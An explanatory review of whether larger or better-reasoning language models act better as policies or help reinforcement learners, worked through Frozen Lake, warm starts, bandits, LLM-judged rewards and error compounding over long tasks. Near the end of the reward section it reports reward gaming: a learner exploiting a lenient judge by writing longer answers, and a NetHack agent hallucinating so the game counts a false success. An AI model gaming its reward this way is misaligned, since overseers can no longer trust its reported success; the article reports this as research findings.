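# Do larger or better-reasoning language models make better decisions in sequential tasks?

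## What does it mean for a language model to act as a policy, and what counts as better?

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and writes more of it, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Most tests of these models pose a question, such as a mathematics problem, and grade the answer right or wrong. The same model can also choose the actions in a task that takes many steps. A program describes the current situation in text, the model names an action, and the program carries it out and describes the new situation. This repeats until the task ends. A model used this way is a *policy*, the term in reinforcement learning (the study of how to learn good behaviour from rewards) for any rule that picks an action in each situation.

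Larger models usually do better on reasoning questions, as do models that write out their reasoning at length or take a vote among many answers. *Improving the Data-efficiency of Reinforcement Learning by Warm-starting with LLM* (Duong, Yang and Zhang, 2025) looked for the same advantage in a few classic control tasks, which take many steps, and found no clear sign of it. Results differ in other settings, partly because researchers use the same name for different measures. A game small enough to solve exactly can show how these measures differ.

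### A grid with four holes

In the Farama Foundation's *Frozen Lake*, a standard toy problem, a player crosses a 4 by 4 sheet of ice:

```
S F F F
F H F H
F F F H
H F F G
```

S is the start, G the goal, F safe ice and H a hole. The squares are numbered 0 to 15 from the top left, row by row, with holes at 5, 7, 11 and 12. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. The game ends at the goal, in a hole, or after 100 moves. Because the ice is slippery, a move goes in the chosen direction one time in three, and in each of the two perpendicular directions one time in three. A move off the edge leaves the player in place.

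This is a *Markov decision process* (MDP). It has a set of states $S$ (the squares), a set of actions $A$ (left, down, right, up), transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ and a reward $R(s,a)$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so how the player got to square 9 makes no difference to what happens there. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives a probability for each action in each state. One game is an *episode*, its number of steps $T$ is the *horizon*, and its total reward is the *return*. Policies rank by expected return,

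$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big],$$

though many papers also shrink later rewards by a discount factor. In Frozen Lake $J(\pi)$ is just the probability of reaching the goal.

The *value* $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onward under policy $\pi$. The *Q-value* $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. A star marks the best possible policy, for which

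$$Q^*(s,a)=R(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s'),\qquad V^*(s)=\max_a Q^*(s,a).$$

*Dynamic programming* solves these equations when $P$ and $R$ are known, for instance by starting from the last step and working backwards. Without the 100-move limit, the start square has $V^*=14/17$, about 0.824, so even perfect play loses more than one game in six. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) reports 0.822 with the slip chance rounded to 0.33.

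In square 4, just below the start, the best move is "left", against the edge, because the hole at 5 is on the right. "Down" looks more natural because it heads towards the goal, but it slides into the hole one time in three, so $Q^*(4,\text{down})=(0.824+0.824+0)/3=0.549$. "Left" can slip up or down but never right, and $Q^*(4,\text{left})=0.824$. Choosing "down" instead of "left" therefore cuts the player's chance of reaching the goal by a third.

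*Regret* is the reward lost compared with always taking the best action. It is 0.824 − 0.549 = 0.275 for that single move and $J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)$ for a whole policy.

### One step of a language-model policy

*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) writes the policy as a composition of three functions, $\pi(s)=O(f(I(s)))$. The encoder $I$ turns the state into a prompt, the model $f$ turns the prompt into a reply, and the parser $O$ turns the reply into an action. Everything except $f$ (prompts, memory, any tools, parsing code) is the *harness*, which matters a good deal to the policy's decisions.

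Encoders differ in how they present the map to the model. The Frozen Lake prompt of Gross and colleagues is a short paragraph containing the positions of the holes and the goal, the slip probability, the player's current square and an instruction to return only the action name. *Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein, 2025) supplies the map twice, as coordinates and as a drawing in characters. Duong and colleagues leave the map out, so their model receives its own position and has to find the holes by experience.

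If the prompt contains the map and the rules, it doesn't need a history, because the Markov property makes the past irrelevant. Without the map, the past is the only source of information about the holes, and since a language model retains nothing between calls, the harness has to put that history back into the prompt. Duong and colleagues therefore add a running record of the rewards at each visited square. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) include a list of the most recent states, actions and rewards.

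The model then replies, usually with some reasoning followed by an action. Only the action reaches the environment. In the formal set-up of *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025), the "thought" has no effect on the transition. Duong and colleagues print two replies to the same Frozen Lake prompt, with the player at the start. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, wrote two sentences, got the coordinates of the square below wrong, and chose down. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model of the same size trained to reason at length, wrote several pages. It assumed a 5 by 5 grid, claimed to remember a map that nobody had given it, and traced routes across that map. It then decided to go right but answered with action 1, which is left. On the standard map, all four first moves are equally good if the move limit is ignored, so the return would not reflect any of these errors.

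The last step is the parser, which extracts an action from the model's reply. Duong and colleagues take the last number in the reply, and they report extraction failures. Schmied and colleagues search for the pattern "ACTION=X", and Dilkes and colleagues for text between action tags. When the parser finds no valid action, Gross and colleagues fall back on a default action or raise an error, Schmied and colleagues play a random move, and Dilkes and colleagues leave the player in place and subtract 0.5 from the reward. Under this last rule, an untrained model with 3 billion parameters averaged −0.158 on a non-slippery Frozen Lake. No move in the game itself reduces the reward, so the average is negative only because of badly formed replies. A method that only taught the model to close its tags would raise that score.

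### Bandits, MDPs and partly observed tasks

A *bandit* is a task with no changing state. In one version that Schmied and colleagues use, the model faces five buttons with unknown average payoffs and presses one at a time, for 50 presses. If $\mu^*$ is the best button's average payoff and $\mu_{a_t}$ is the average payoff of the button pressed at step $t$, the expected regret is the sum of $\mu^*-\mu_{a_t}$ over all presses. Because no press changes the buttons, the model has nothing to plan. The only difficulty is trying each button often enough to find the best one without wasting presses on the rest.

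In Frozen Lake with the map in the prompt, by contrast, the model has nothing to discover, but each move changes which moves come next.

In a *partly observed* task, the model sees only an observation that depends on a hidden state. *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making* (Zhang, Aghaei and Saghafian, 2026) describes the standard treatment, which is to keep a belief (a probability for each possible hidden state), update it by Bayes' rule after each observation, and choose actions based on it. Frozen Lake without the map is partly observed if the map counts as part of the hidden state. The task then requires exploration, memory and planning at once, and a poor result does not show which of them failed. Most practical agent tasks are also partly observed. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), for example, models tool use and coding as partly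 observed tasks with a single reward at the end.

### The methods under test

A question with one final answer is also an MDP, though a degenerate one. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) treats it as a task with horizon 1, where the prompt is the only state, the whole reply is the action, and the episode then ends. *Hista and Numca* (2026) instead treats the text so far as the state and each token as an action. In both versions, nothing outside the text changes before the model gives its answer. The model can therefore correct a wrong line by writing more, whereas a player who has fallen into a hole can't undo the move. The methods below were all developed under these easy conditions.

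*Model size* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. The Qwen 2.5 models in several of these experiments have from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. A larger network fits its training text more closely and tends to store more facts and solution patterns, which is often enough to answer an exam question.

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the model further on given examples. For an example with tokens $u_1,\dots,u_L$, it adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to lower the loss $-\sum_i \log p_\theta(u_i \mid u_{<i})$, which makes each token more probable given the ones before it. If the examples are worked solutions, the model learns their steps and format.

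*Chain of thought* is reasoning text that the model writes before its answer. Each token it writes becomes input for the next, so the model can work out intermediate results and build on them. Models trained to think before answering produce a *long chain of thought*, often thousands of tokens, which gives them room to try an approach, notice an error and start again.

*Majority voting* samples several answers to the same question and takes the most frequent one. Wrong answers tend to differ from one another, so the right answer can be the most frequent even if individual samples are often wrong.

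*Best-of-N* samples N candidates and keeps the one that a scorer rates highest. It helps when checking an answer is easier than producing one, as with a program that can be run against tests. Like voting, it is a form of *test-time scaling*, which means using more computation when the model is run, without changing its weights.

### Three claims under one sentence

"Better reasoners make better decisions" can mean any of the following.

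1. The model acts better itself. Put it in the loop as the policy, and $J(\pi)$ goes up.
2. The model is more useful to a separate reinforcement learner, for which it supplies data, rewards or advice.
3. The model is a better starting point for its own reinforcement learning, in which rewards from the task change its weights.

Duong and colleagues mainly test how useful a language model is to a separate learner. The language model plays the first ten episodes, and a small conventional network trains on the record of those episodes before it plays for itself (a *warm start*). *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (2025) has a similar aim in digital health and compares policies learned from model-generated samples with policies learned from human-generated ones. Dilkes and colleagues train the language model itself.

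Evidence for one claim is weak evidence for the others. A policy that wanders over the lake and reaches the goal one time in five performs poorly, but its record covers the goal, the holes and most of the squares between, and a separate learner can learn a lot from that. The record of a policy that never leaves the top row would be useless to that learner, however safe the policy. Variety also matters for a model's own training. The method of Dilkes and colleagues scores each episode against the average of a group of episodes, so a model that gets the same return every time has nothing to learn from.

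### Yardsticks

A player that moves uniformly at random reaches the goal on the standard map about 1.4% of the time. Slipping does not change this, because a random direction that slips at random is still random. If there is no move limit, the player falls into a hole the rest of the time, or about 98.6%.

Gross and colleagues computed the exact probability of falling for five small open models. Four of them came out between 0.96 and 0.98, hardly better than chance. The fifth, Mistral 7B, never fell, but it reached only four squares. The only way to do that on this map is to push up against the top edge for ever, so it could not win. A *deep Q-network* (DQN), a conventional reinforcement learner that estimates Q-values by trial and error, fell with probability 0.18 on the same task, which matches optimal play.

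These were small models without recent training. Late in 2026, Gross gave two much stronger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, the full rules of the game and had them write out the weights of small neural networks to play it. All six networks reached the optimum of 0.822. The models planned once from a complete description instead of choosing each move, and they may well have seen this famous game in training, but language models can clearly now solve Frozen Lake when given the map.

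A DQN shows what practice on the task can achieve, but it isn't directly comparable to a prompted model. Dilkes and colleagues trained theirs for 6 million episodes, while a prompted model starts from a page of rules. In bandits, the usual upper reference is UCB, an algorithm that adds a bonus to the estimated payoff of rarely tried options.

Raw returns from different tasks do not compare, so it helps to place each on a scale from random to optimal:

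$$\text{normalised return}=\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\text{random}})}{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\text{random}})}.$$

A policy that wins half its games of Frozen Lake has a normalised score of (0.50 − 0.014)/(0.824 − 0.014) = 0.60. Leaving out the random baseline can make a model look much better than it is. Zhang and colleagues report an *optimality gap*, the share of the optimal reward that a policy misses, on a small energy-management task. At a horizon of 15 steps, a prompted model without fine-tuning had a gap of 43.2%, so it earned more than half of the optimal reward. But random actions had a gap of 46.4%, so the model had covered only about 7% of the distance from random to optimal.

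Some studies skip the return and count how often the model picks the best action over a list of states. This *step-level action quality* is cheaper to measure, and in a task with a step limit there is an exact link between the two:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\big(V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big],$$

with $V^*$ and $Q^*$ taken over the steps that remain. The sum runs over the states that the policy actually visits, and it weighs each mistake by its cost. A plain count does neither. On a taxi task, Gross found two networks that chose an optimal action in only 39% of states and still completed every job, because their mistakes all lay where they did no harm. In another run, which required the taxi never to carry a passenger on low fuel, a round of corrections raised the share of optimal actions from 37.9% to 98.4%. The probability of meeting the requirement fell from 1 to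 0.

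## Does a stronger language model help a separate reinforcement learner?

A policy that performs badly can still produce useful data, so a language model may help a separate learner with a task that it can't do well itself. Duong and colleagues built an algorithm called LORO ("LLM Off-policy pre-train, RL On-policy") on this idea, then tried to improve it with more capable language models.

### Ten episodes of data, then ordinary learning

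LORO works in three stages:

1. A language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, plays the first ten episodes, and a program stores each state, action and reward.
2. A small conventional network trains on this record for 1,000 steps, without playing.
3. The network plays all the remaining episodes and keeps learning from its own experience. ("On-policy" here only means that the learner collects its own data.)

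Where the actions form a short list, the learner is a double deep Q-network (DDQN). This is a DQN that picks the best next action with one copy of the network and estimates its value with another, which curbs overestimates. Where the action is a continuous number, the learner is soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains a policy alongside its Q-values and favours varied actions. Both can learn from another player's moves. An ordinary DQN, for example, adjusts $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

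$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The target uses the best next action, whatever the recorded player did next. Suppose one episode walks neatly to the middle of the lake and then falls into a hole, while another wanders to the middle and then reaches the goal. The learner can join the two good halves into a route better than either.

The theory behind LORO assumes *coverage*: the language model's episodes must include, often enough, the states and actions that an optimal policy would visit. Duong and colleagues state this only in words. A common way to put a number on it is

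$$C=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi^*}(s,a)}{d^{\pi_{\text{LLM}}}(s,a)},$$

where $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the share of steps in which policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. If the optimal policy spends 10% of its steps on a move that makes up 1% of the data, $C$ is at least 10. If the move never occurs in the data, $C$ is infinite. The language model's own return appears nowhere in the formula.

The formal guarantee comes from earlier theory about learners that mix old data with new. But the learner that Duong and colleagues tested discarded the language model's data after pre-training, so the guarantee does not strictly apply to it.

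The experiments used six small tasks from OpenAI's Gym collection. One is Frozen Lake. In Cliff Walking, the player crosses a 4 by 12 grid, losing 1 point per move and 100 for stepping off a cliff. Cart Pole gives 1 point for every step that a pole stays balanced on a moving cart, and Pendulum gives a higher score the closer a swinging rod is to upright. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and the player loses 1 point per step until it gets there. The last task is the Atari game Pong, with the positions of the ball and paddles supplied as numbers. Each run lasted 150 to 300 episodes, and there were five random seeds.

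LORO beat both the language models playing alone (the 7B and 32B versions of Qwen 2.5) and the same learner starting from scratch. It needed a half to a tenth as much data as the learner from scratch, and collected up to four times as much reward. In four of the six tasks, both learners eventually found the optimal policy. In the other two, LORO did not find it but still did better than the learner from scratch.

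The benefit disappeared when Duong and colleagues replaced the language model's ten episodes with random play or with episodes from a reinforcement learner that was just starting out. Results were also much worse when they skipped the separate pre-training stage and mixed the language model's data into later training instead. Neither the number of pre-training steps nor the number of language-model episodes made a clear difference. On Cart Pole, however, LORO could do worse than learning from scratch, possibly because the task is so easy to learn unaided.

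### The capability tests

Duong and colleagues then varied the language model and how they used it, and saw no clear link between model size and LORO's reward across the six tasks. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, was not useful. The 7B model was more fragile than larger ones in a few settings, such as Frozen Lake when the prompt contained a raw log of past moves instead of a list of holes and safe squares.

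The models played poorly when the prompt asked only for an action, and their policies became useful only when they used chain of thought before choosing one. Majority voting and best-of-N both performed poorly without chain of thought, and Duong and colleagues report no results for either method combined with it.

Duong and colleagues also tried two ways to improve on ordinary chain of thought. They tested supervised fine-tuning on about 500 to 3,000 samples in Frozen Lake, Cliff Walking and Pendulum, and a model trained to produce long chains of thought in Frozen Lake only. Neither gave a clear gain. They concluded that making a language model more capable does not directly improve reinforcement learning.

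Some of their own results limit that conclusion, since going from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters helped, and so did letting the model reason before acting. The language model seems to need a modest level of ability to be any use, but the benefit of improving it beyond that level is hard to see. Further improvements may not matter, or these experiments may have been unable to detect their effect.

### Could the experiments have detected a difference?

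The ablations plot the reward of the downstream learner, which has at least 140 episodes of its own to make up for a poor start. Duong and colleagues note that learners given different amounts of language-model data all converge to similar performance fairly quickly. If a learner can reach similar performance from many starting points, its final reward is an insensitive measure of how well the language model played.

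The pre-training settings may also have made the comparison less sensitive. A DQN computes its targets with a frozen copy of its network, updated here every 1,000 steps. Pre-training also lasted 1,000 steps. If the interval counts training steps, as is usual, the frozen copy kept its random starting values throughout, so pre-training could carry a reward back by only one move. In that case, a better player's data could make little difference in Frozen Lake, where holes and safe ice both give a reward of 0. Longer pre-training would remove this limit, but tests of it also showed no clear trend.

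There is also the matter of sample size. Suppose that two language models play Frozen Lake for 50 independent episodes each, and that one reaches the goal in 30% of them and the other in 45%. The second is half as good again. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.30\times0.70}{50}+\frac{0.45\times0.55}{50}}\approx0.096,$$

so the gap of 0.15 is about 1.6 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of 1.96. If those were the true success rates, an experiment of this size would detect the difference only about 35% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, each model would need

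$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.30\times0.70+0.45\times0.55)}{0.15^2}\approx160$$

episodes. Ten episodes in each of five seeds make 50, and they are not independent. The Frozen Lake prompt lists the holes found so far. Since falling into a hole ends an episode, the list is only useful if it carries over to the next one, and a model that finds the holes early will do better in all its later episodes. For the learner's own curves, the independent unit is the seed. With five seeds on each side, a standard t-test has 80% power only when the true difference is about two standard deviations.

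The test of long chain of thought also has problems. Duong and colleagues capped every reply at 2,000 tokens, which is tight for a model that may write thousands, and took the last number in the reply as the action. If a reply is cut off at the cap, the recorded action is whatever number came last, quite possibly a coordinate. A complete reply can also produce an action that contradicts its reasoning. In the Frozen Lake transcript, the long-reasoning model argued for right but answered with the number for left, so LORO would store "left" as the model's choice and train the learner on it. One transcript can't show how often this happened. But the prompt contained no map, so longer reasoning had few facts to work with, which makes this form of Frozen Lake a poor test of its benefits.

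The fine-tuning test was also small. It used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original network unchanged, and Duong and colleagues think that 500 to 3,000 samples were too few to make a difference. Together, the experiments rule out a large and consistent benefit from stronger models in these six tasks, but not moderate benefits.

### Why ten mediocre episodes can be enough

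Still, there is good reason to expect a plateau. Suppose the learner mainly needs at least one successful crossing in its ten Frozen Lake episodes. If a player succeeds in each episode with probability $p$, the probability of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^{10}$. This is a case of *pass@N*, the probability that at least one of N attempts succeeds.

| Player's success rate | Chance of at least one crossing in ten episodes |
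|---|---|
| 0.014 (random play) | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 0.65 |
| 0.30 | 0.97 |
| 0.45 | 0.997 |

Raising the success rate from 0.30 to 0.45 increases the player's own return by half, but increases the chance that the data contains a crossing by less than three percentage points. Moving from random play to a success rate of 0.10 increases that chance fivefold. A single crossing is a crude measure of coverage, but the calculation fits what Duong and colleagues found. Random data and data from the 0.5B model did not help the learner, data from the 7B model clearly did, and data from larger models helped little more.

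By the same reasoning, model quality should matter more on longer tasks, where even a fairly good player rarely succeeds. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (Kadkol and Wong, 2026) provides a test. The language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, writes a short program that plays in its place, and a DQN trains on the program's successful episodes before playing for itself. The program also supplies some of the exploratory moves during training, so the method is more than a warm start.

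Kadkol and Wong tested how much the program's quality matters by writing a bad, a good and a best version by hand, imitating the range they had seen from language models. They tried all three in small grid worlds where the agent sees only nearby squares. In an empty room with a goal, and in a task where the agent fetches a key to unlock a door, all three learners reached similar returns within a million steps. In a third task, the agent must also put down the key and fetch a box from the next room. There the learner with the bad program levelled off near 0.1, while the other two started at 0.3 to 0.4 and kept improving. The quality of the data therefore made a lasting difference only on the longer task, as the coverage argument predicts.

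How the learner uses the data also matters. In a second experiment on the box task, Kadkol and Wong started from an optimal program and replaced one or two of its eight rules with random moves. With random moves at the door, the program's own return stayed near 0.88, since the agent soon opens the door by luck. Random moves in the search for the box cut the return to about 0.2. With the ordinary warm start, learners began by copying the program, but their returns fell to almost zero after 0.5 to 1 million steps and had mostly recovered to between 0.4 and 0.7 by 2 million.

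Their alternative, *value warm start*, uses the data only to estimate how promising each situation is. It sets $Q(o,a)=V(o)$ for every action $a$, where $o$ is what the agent observes, so the learner starts with no preference among actions. With one rule damaged, most learners then reached about 0.9 within half a million steps, with no collapse. Changing the warm-start method therefore made a bigger difference than most of the damage to the program. A comparison of language models that uses only one warm-start method, as LORO's does, might give different results with another.

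A warm start can also fail to generalize when the learner is itself a language model. In *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model first imitated a stronger model's episodes and then was trained with reinforcement learning. It earned more reward on the training tasks than a model without the warm start, but had no advantage on held-out tasks.

### Good players can explore too little

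A better player may even produce worse coverage, because it rarely tries actions it considers bad. Chen, Zhang and Zhu (2024), in *Efficient Sequential Decision Making with Large Language Models*, found this in *contextual bandits*. In each round, the learner sees a new text, picks a label for it, and finds out only whether that label was right.

On a task with 311 possible labels, a conventional bandit algorithm averaged a reward of 0.118 per round, and a language model with 780 million parameters averaged 0.124. A system that switched between them averaged 0.179. It first chose between them with equal probability, then shifted towards whichever earned more, and after an early period used the bandit algorithm almost all the time. By then the bandit algorithm was much better than it was on its own, because it had learned from the rounds in which the language model chose the label.

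But those rounds were not enough by themselves. A bandit algorithm that learned only from the language model's choices scored 0.067, well below the 0.118 it reached through its own exploration. When Chen and colleagues removed a safeguard that reserves some rounds for the bandit algorithm, the system used the language model in more than 99% of rounds, and its reward fell to 0.124, the same as the language model's.

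Size had only a small effect. The combined system scored 0.171 with a language model of 80 million parameters and 0.179 with one nearly ten times as large. On a bigger task, with more than 13,000 labels, the 80-million-parameter model raised the reward from about 0.05 to 0.34, even though the system used it in only 1.5% of rounds. These models are tiny by current standards, and a bandit task requires no planning. But the results support the idea that a separate learner can benefit a lot from a small language model, provided that the learner also explores on its own.

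### Advice for a learner that is lost

The plateau does not appear in every study. *When to ASK* (Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters as advisers to an agent already trained on Frozen Lake. At each step, the method estimates the agent's uncertainty by measuring how much its action probabilities vary when parts of its network are switched off at random. If the uncertainty is above a threshold, the language model receives a description of the position and the agent's suggested move, and chooses the move itself. The agent's routes were close to the shortest possible, so the ice was evidently not slippery.

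On new maps of the same size as the agent's training maps, no language model helped noticeably. On 8 by 8 maps, the agent earned a reward of 0.79 both alone and with the 72B model. The 3B model lowered the reward to 0.71 by overriding good moves.

Monteiro and colleagues then moved the agent trained on 8 by 8 maps to smaller ones, where on its own it almost never reached the goal. The differences between advisers became very large:

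| Adviser | Reward on 4 by 4 maps | Reward on 7 by 7 maps |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.5B | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| 3B | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 7B | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 14B | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| 32B | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| 72B | 0.95 | 0.68 |

Reward did not rise steadily with size, since the 1.5B model beat models several times larger, but only the two largest were reliable. In this second test, the agent's uncertainty was above the threshold at every step, so the language model chose every move after seeing the agent's suggestion. This is closer to using the language model as the policy than as a teacher. LORO's learner can correct a bad start with further practice, but the agent here did no further learning, so it could not learn to correct the language model's mistakes.

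### Rewards instead of actions

A language model can also help a learner by judging its progress, without proposing any moves. *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) compared using a language model as the policy, which chooses the moves, with using one as the source of rewards. It tested both in four settings: web pages (MiniWob), the word game Wordle, the dungeon game NetHack, and simulated robot arms (MetaWorld). The policy was GPT-4o with worked examples, chain of thought and self-criticism. The rewards came from weaker open models, Llama 3 for text and PaliGemma for images.

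The most reliable way to obtain rewards was to show the model two observations $o_1$ and $o_2$ and ask which showed more progress. A small network then learns a reward $r$ that fits these answers under the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(o_1\text{ preferred to }o_2)=\frac{e^{r(o_1)}}{e^{r(o_1)}+e^{r(o_2)}}.$$

A conventional learner trains only on $r$, not on the task's real reward. On the web pages, the learner did about as well as GPT-4o acting directly. On the other three tasks it did much better, even though it relied on weaker language models.

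Part of the explanation seems to be that the language models were poor at predicting what their actions would do. Klissarov and colleagues asked a model to pick which of two observations came next, or which action had led from one observation to the next, and it did relatively poorly at both. When asked to write out the next observation in full, it was right 65% of the time on web pages, 28% in Wordle and never in NetHack. A language model that judges a separate learner's progress can do without this ability. It has to recognise that an open door is progress, while the learner works out by trial and error how to open it.

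However, the comparison is uneven because the learner practises in the environment, whereas GPT-4o acts without any training on the task. In one breakdown, the reward-based learner succeeded 0% of the time before practice, 22% after 128,000 steps and 72% after a million. The result therefore shows that judging combined with practice beats acting without practice, but it does not show that these models judge better than they act.

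Learned rewards can also make practice more efficient. In a grid world with a key, a locked door and a goal, the environment gives a reward only at the goal, but the learned reward also rose when the agent picked up the key and when it opened the door. The learner then needed only a fraction of the usual steps. In an earlier version of the paper, from 2024, the learned rewards correlated almost perfectly with the value function of a near-optimal Wordle player. A reward that resembles the optimal value function, $V^*$, lets the learner judge a move by its immediate result, without waiting for the end of the episode.

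The Bradley–Terry formula suggests why a mediocre judge can be good enough. Suppose that a judge prefers the better of two observations with probability $q$, and that its mistakes are random. With enough comparisons, the fitted rewards satisfy

$$r(o_{\text{better}})-r(o_{\text{worse}})=\log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

The gap is 2.2 for a judge that is right 90% of the time and 0.4 for one that is right 60% of the time. Both gaps are positive, so both judges rank the observations correctly, and the weaker judge mainly needs more comparisons. But averaging does not remove mistakes that a judge makes consistently. When Klissarov and colleagues changed the meaning of the colours in Wordle, the model's preferences no longer matched real progress until they added hints about the new rules to the prompt.

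### Reward quality and model size

How much the model's strength matters depends on the form of the reward. Klissarov and colleagues also had language models write the reward function as computer code for the robot tasks. When the prompt included background knowledge about the environment, learners succeeded 76% of the time with GPT-4o's code and 10% of the time with Llama 3 70B's. Learners succeeded 72% of the time when the reward came from image comparisons by PaliGemma, a model with only 3 billion parameters. Writing a correct reward function in one attempt is much harder than choosing the better of two images. Among models that made comparisons, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 gave similar results on the text tasks, but Llama 3.2-V, a newer image model, clearly beat PaliGemma.

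Few experiments vary only the language model's size. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) was an early one, and the first in NetHack. The language model judges short messages that the game displays, such as "The door opens." The messages come from recorded games by players of any skill because, as with LORO, good coverage matters more than good play. *Motif* trained agents to reach the third level of the dungeon, using Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters as judges, and larger judges led to higher success rates. This is direct evidence that a stronger model can help a separate learner, though it comes from one task and one family of models.

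*RANGER* (2026) extends the comparison to newer models. Its agent learns to find information by moving through a graph, and a language model "mentor" rewards it for relevant paths. Cutting the mentor from 24 to 8 billion parameters made the results much worse, below those of a baseline method. Raising it to 128 billion improved them only marginally. Performance again levels off, but at a larger model size than in LORO's simple control tasks.

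When the learner is itself a language model, the gains from using a larger model to train it can continue for longer. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) used judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to train a 4-billion-parameter model. When the judges answered without reasoning, each doubling of judge size was associated with a gain of about 136 Elo points for the trained model. On the usual chess scale, this means winning about 69% of comparisons against the model trained with a judge half the size. The gains continued even when the judge was larger than the learner. Judges that reasoned first also improved with size, but less regularly. The 8-billion-parameter judge did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

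The effect also depends on the learner's task. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compares judges of 7 to 72 billion parameters for training a 7-billion-parameter language model. The largest judge led to about 3% higher accuracy than the smallest on a mathematics test, but the differences on programming tests stayed within 1%. With the 7B judge, the learner could raise its reward by writing longer answers. Answer lengths were much more stable with the 72B judge. In *RANGER*, the smallest mentor gave the most generous rewards, which may also have given the agent more errors to exploit. Training pushes a learner toward whatever raises its reward, so a judge that is right on average can still do harm if its mistakes are easy to find.

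A large judge does not remove this danger. In one NetHack task from *Motif*, the agent had to find a character called the Oracle, deep in the dungeon, and it trained on both the game's reward and rewards from the 70B judge. The game recorded success about 30% of the time, but the agent almost never left the first level. It had learned to kill a particular monster, eat the corpse and hallucinate, so that some other creature nearby would eventually look like the Oracle and the game would count the task as done. An agent trained on the game's reward alone did not find this trick. When the researchers gave the same 70B judge a reworded prompt with almost the same meaning, the agent learned to descend and look for the real Oracle.

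## Does a larger model act better over many steps?

When a language model chooses every move, no separate learner makes up for its mistakes. Small differences in accuracy can then grow into large differences in return, depending on how long the task is and what happens after an error.

### How small errors add up

Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the other steps, and that a single error ruins the task. It then completes $H$ steps with probability $p^H$. Setting this equal to a required success rate $s$ and taking logarithms gives the horizon at that success rate:

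$$p^H=s\quad\Rightarrow\quad H=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

| Accuracy per step | Horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 7 steps |
| 0.99 | 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 693 steps |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that short tests understate progress. When $p$ is close to 1, the 50% horizon is about $0.69/(1-p)$, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to a test score but multiplies the horizon by about ten.

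The assumptions rarely hold exactly. *ToolTurns* (2026) tests models on dialogues with three requests each. The models completed 69.6% of single requests, so if errors were independent, they would complete all three in $0.696^3$, or 34%, of dialogues. They actually completed all three in 39.8%, because successes and failures tend to cluster in the same dialogues.

The error rate may not be constant either. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a fixed chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. The 80% horizon should then be about a third as long as the 50% horizon, since $\ln 0.8/\ln 0.5=0.32$. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found 80% horizons that were a sixth to a quarter as long. Ord later concluded that the risk of failure probably declines as a task goes on.

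*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that success rates across different tasks cannot show this. Suppose a model errs on 10% of steps in half of its tasks and on 0.1% of steps in the other half. At the start, its average error rate is about 5%. After 50 steps, nearly all runs on the harder tasks have failed, and the average error rate among the surviving runs is about 0.15%, even though the error rate within each task has not changed. The formula is therefore best applied to one kind of task at a time.

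### Tasks that allow recovery

The most important assumption is that a single error makes the whole task fail. This is true when a player falls into a hole and loses, but not when the player takes a wrong turn on safe ice and can walk back.

A simple model of recovery has two states, on track and off track. At each step, a player on track makes an error with probability $e$, and a player off track recovers with probability $r$. If $x_t$ is the probability of being on track after $t$ steps, then

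$$x_{t+1}=(1-e)\,x_t+r\,(1-x_t).$$

The share of runs on track, $x_t$, eventually settles at $r/(e+r)$, where $e$ is the chance of going off track at each step and $r$ is the chance of recovering. With $e=0.05$ and $r=0.5$, that share is 91%, however long the task lasts. Without recovery, only $0.95^{50}$, or 8%, of runs are still on track after 50 steps.

Real agents fall between these cases. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents operating ordinary computer programs recovered from 54.8% of 1,202 errors. The median recovery took two steps, but the longest took 78. If an agent errs on 5% of steps and the other 45.2% of errors are all fatal, its fatal error rate is 2.3% per step, and its 50% horizon is about 30 steps instead of 14.

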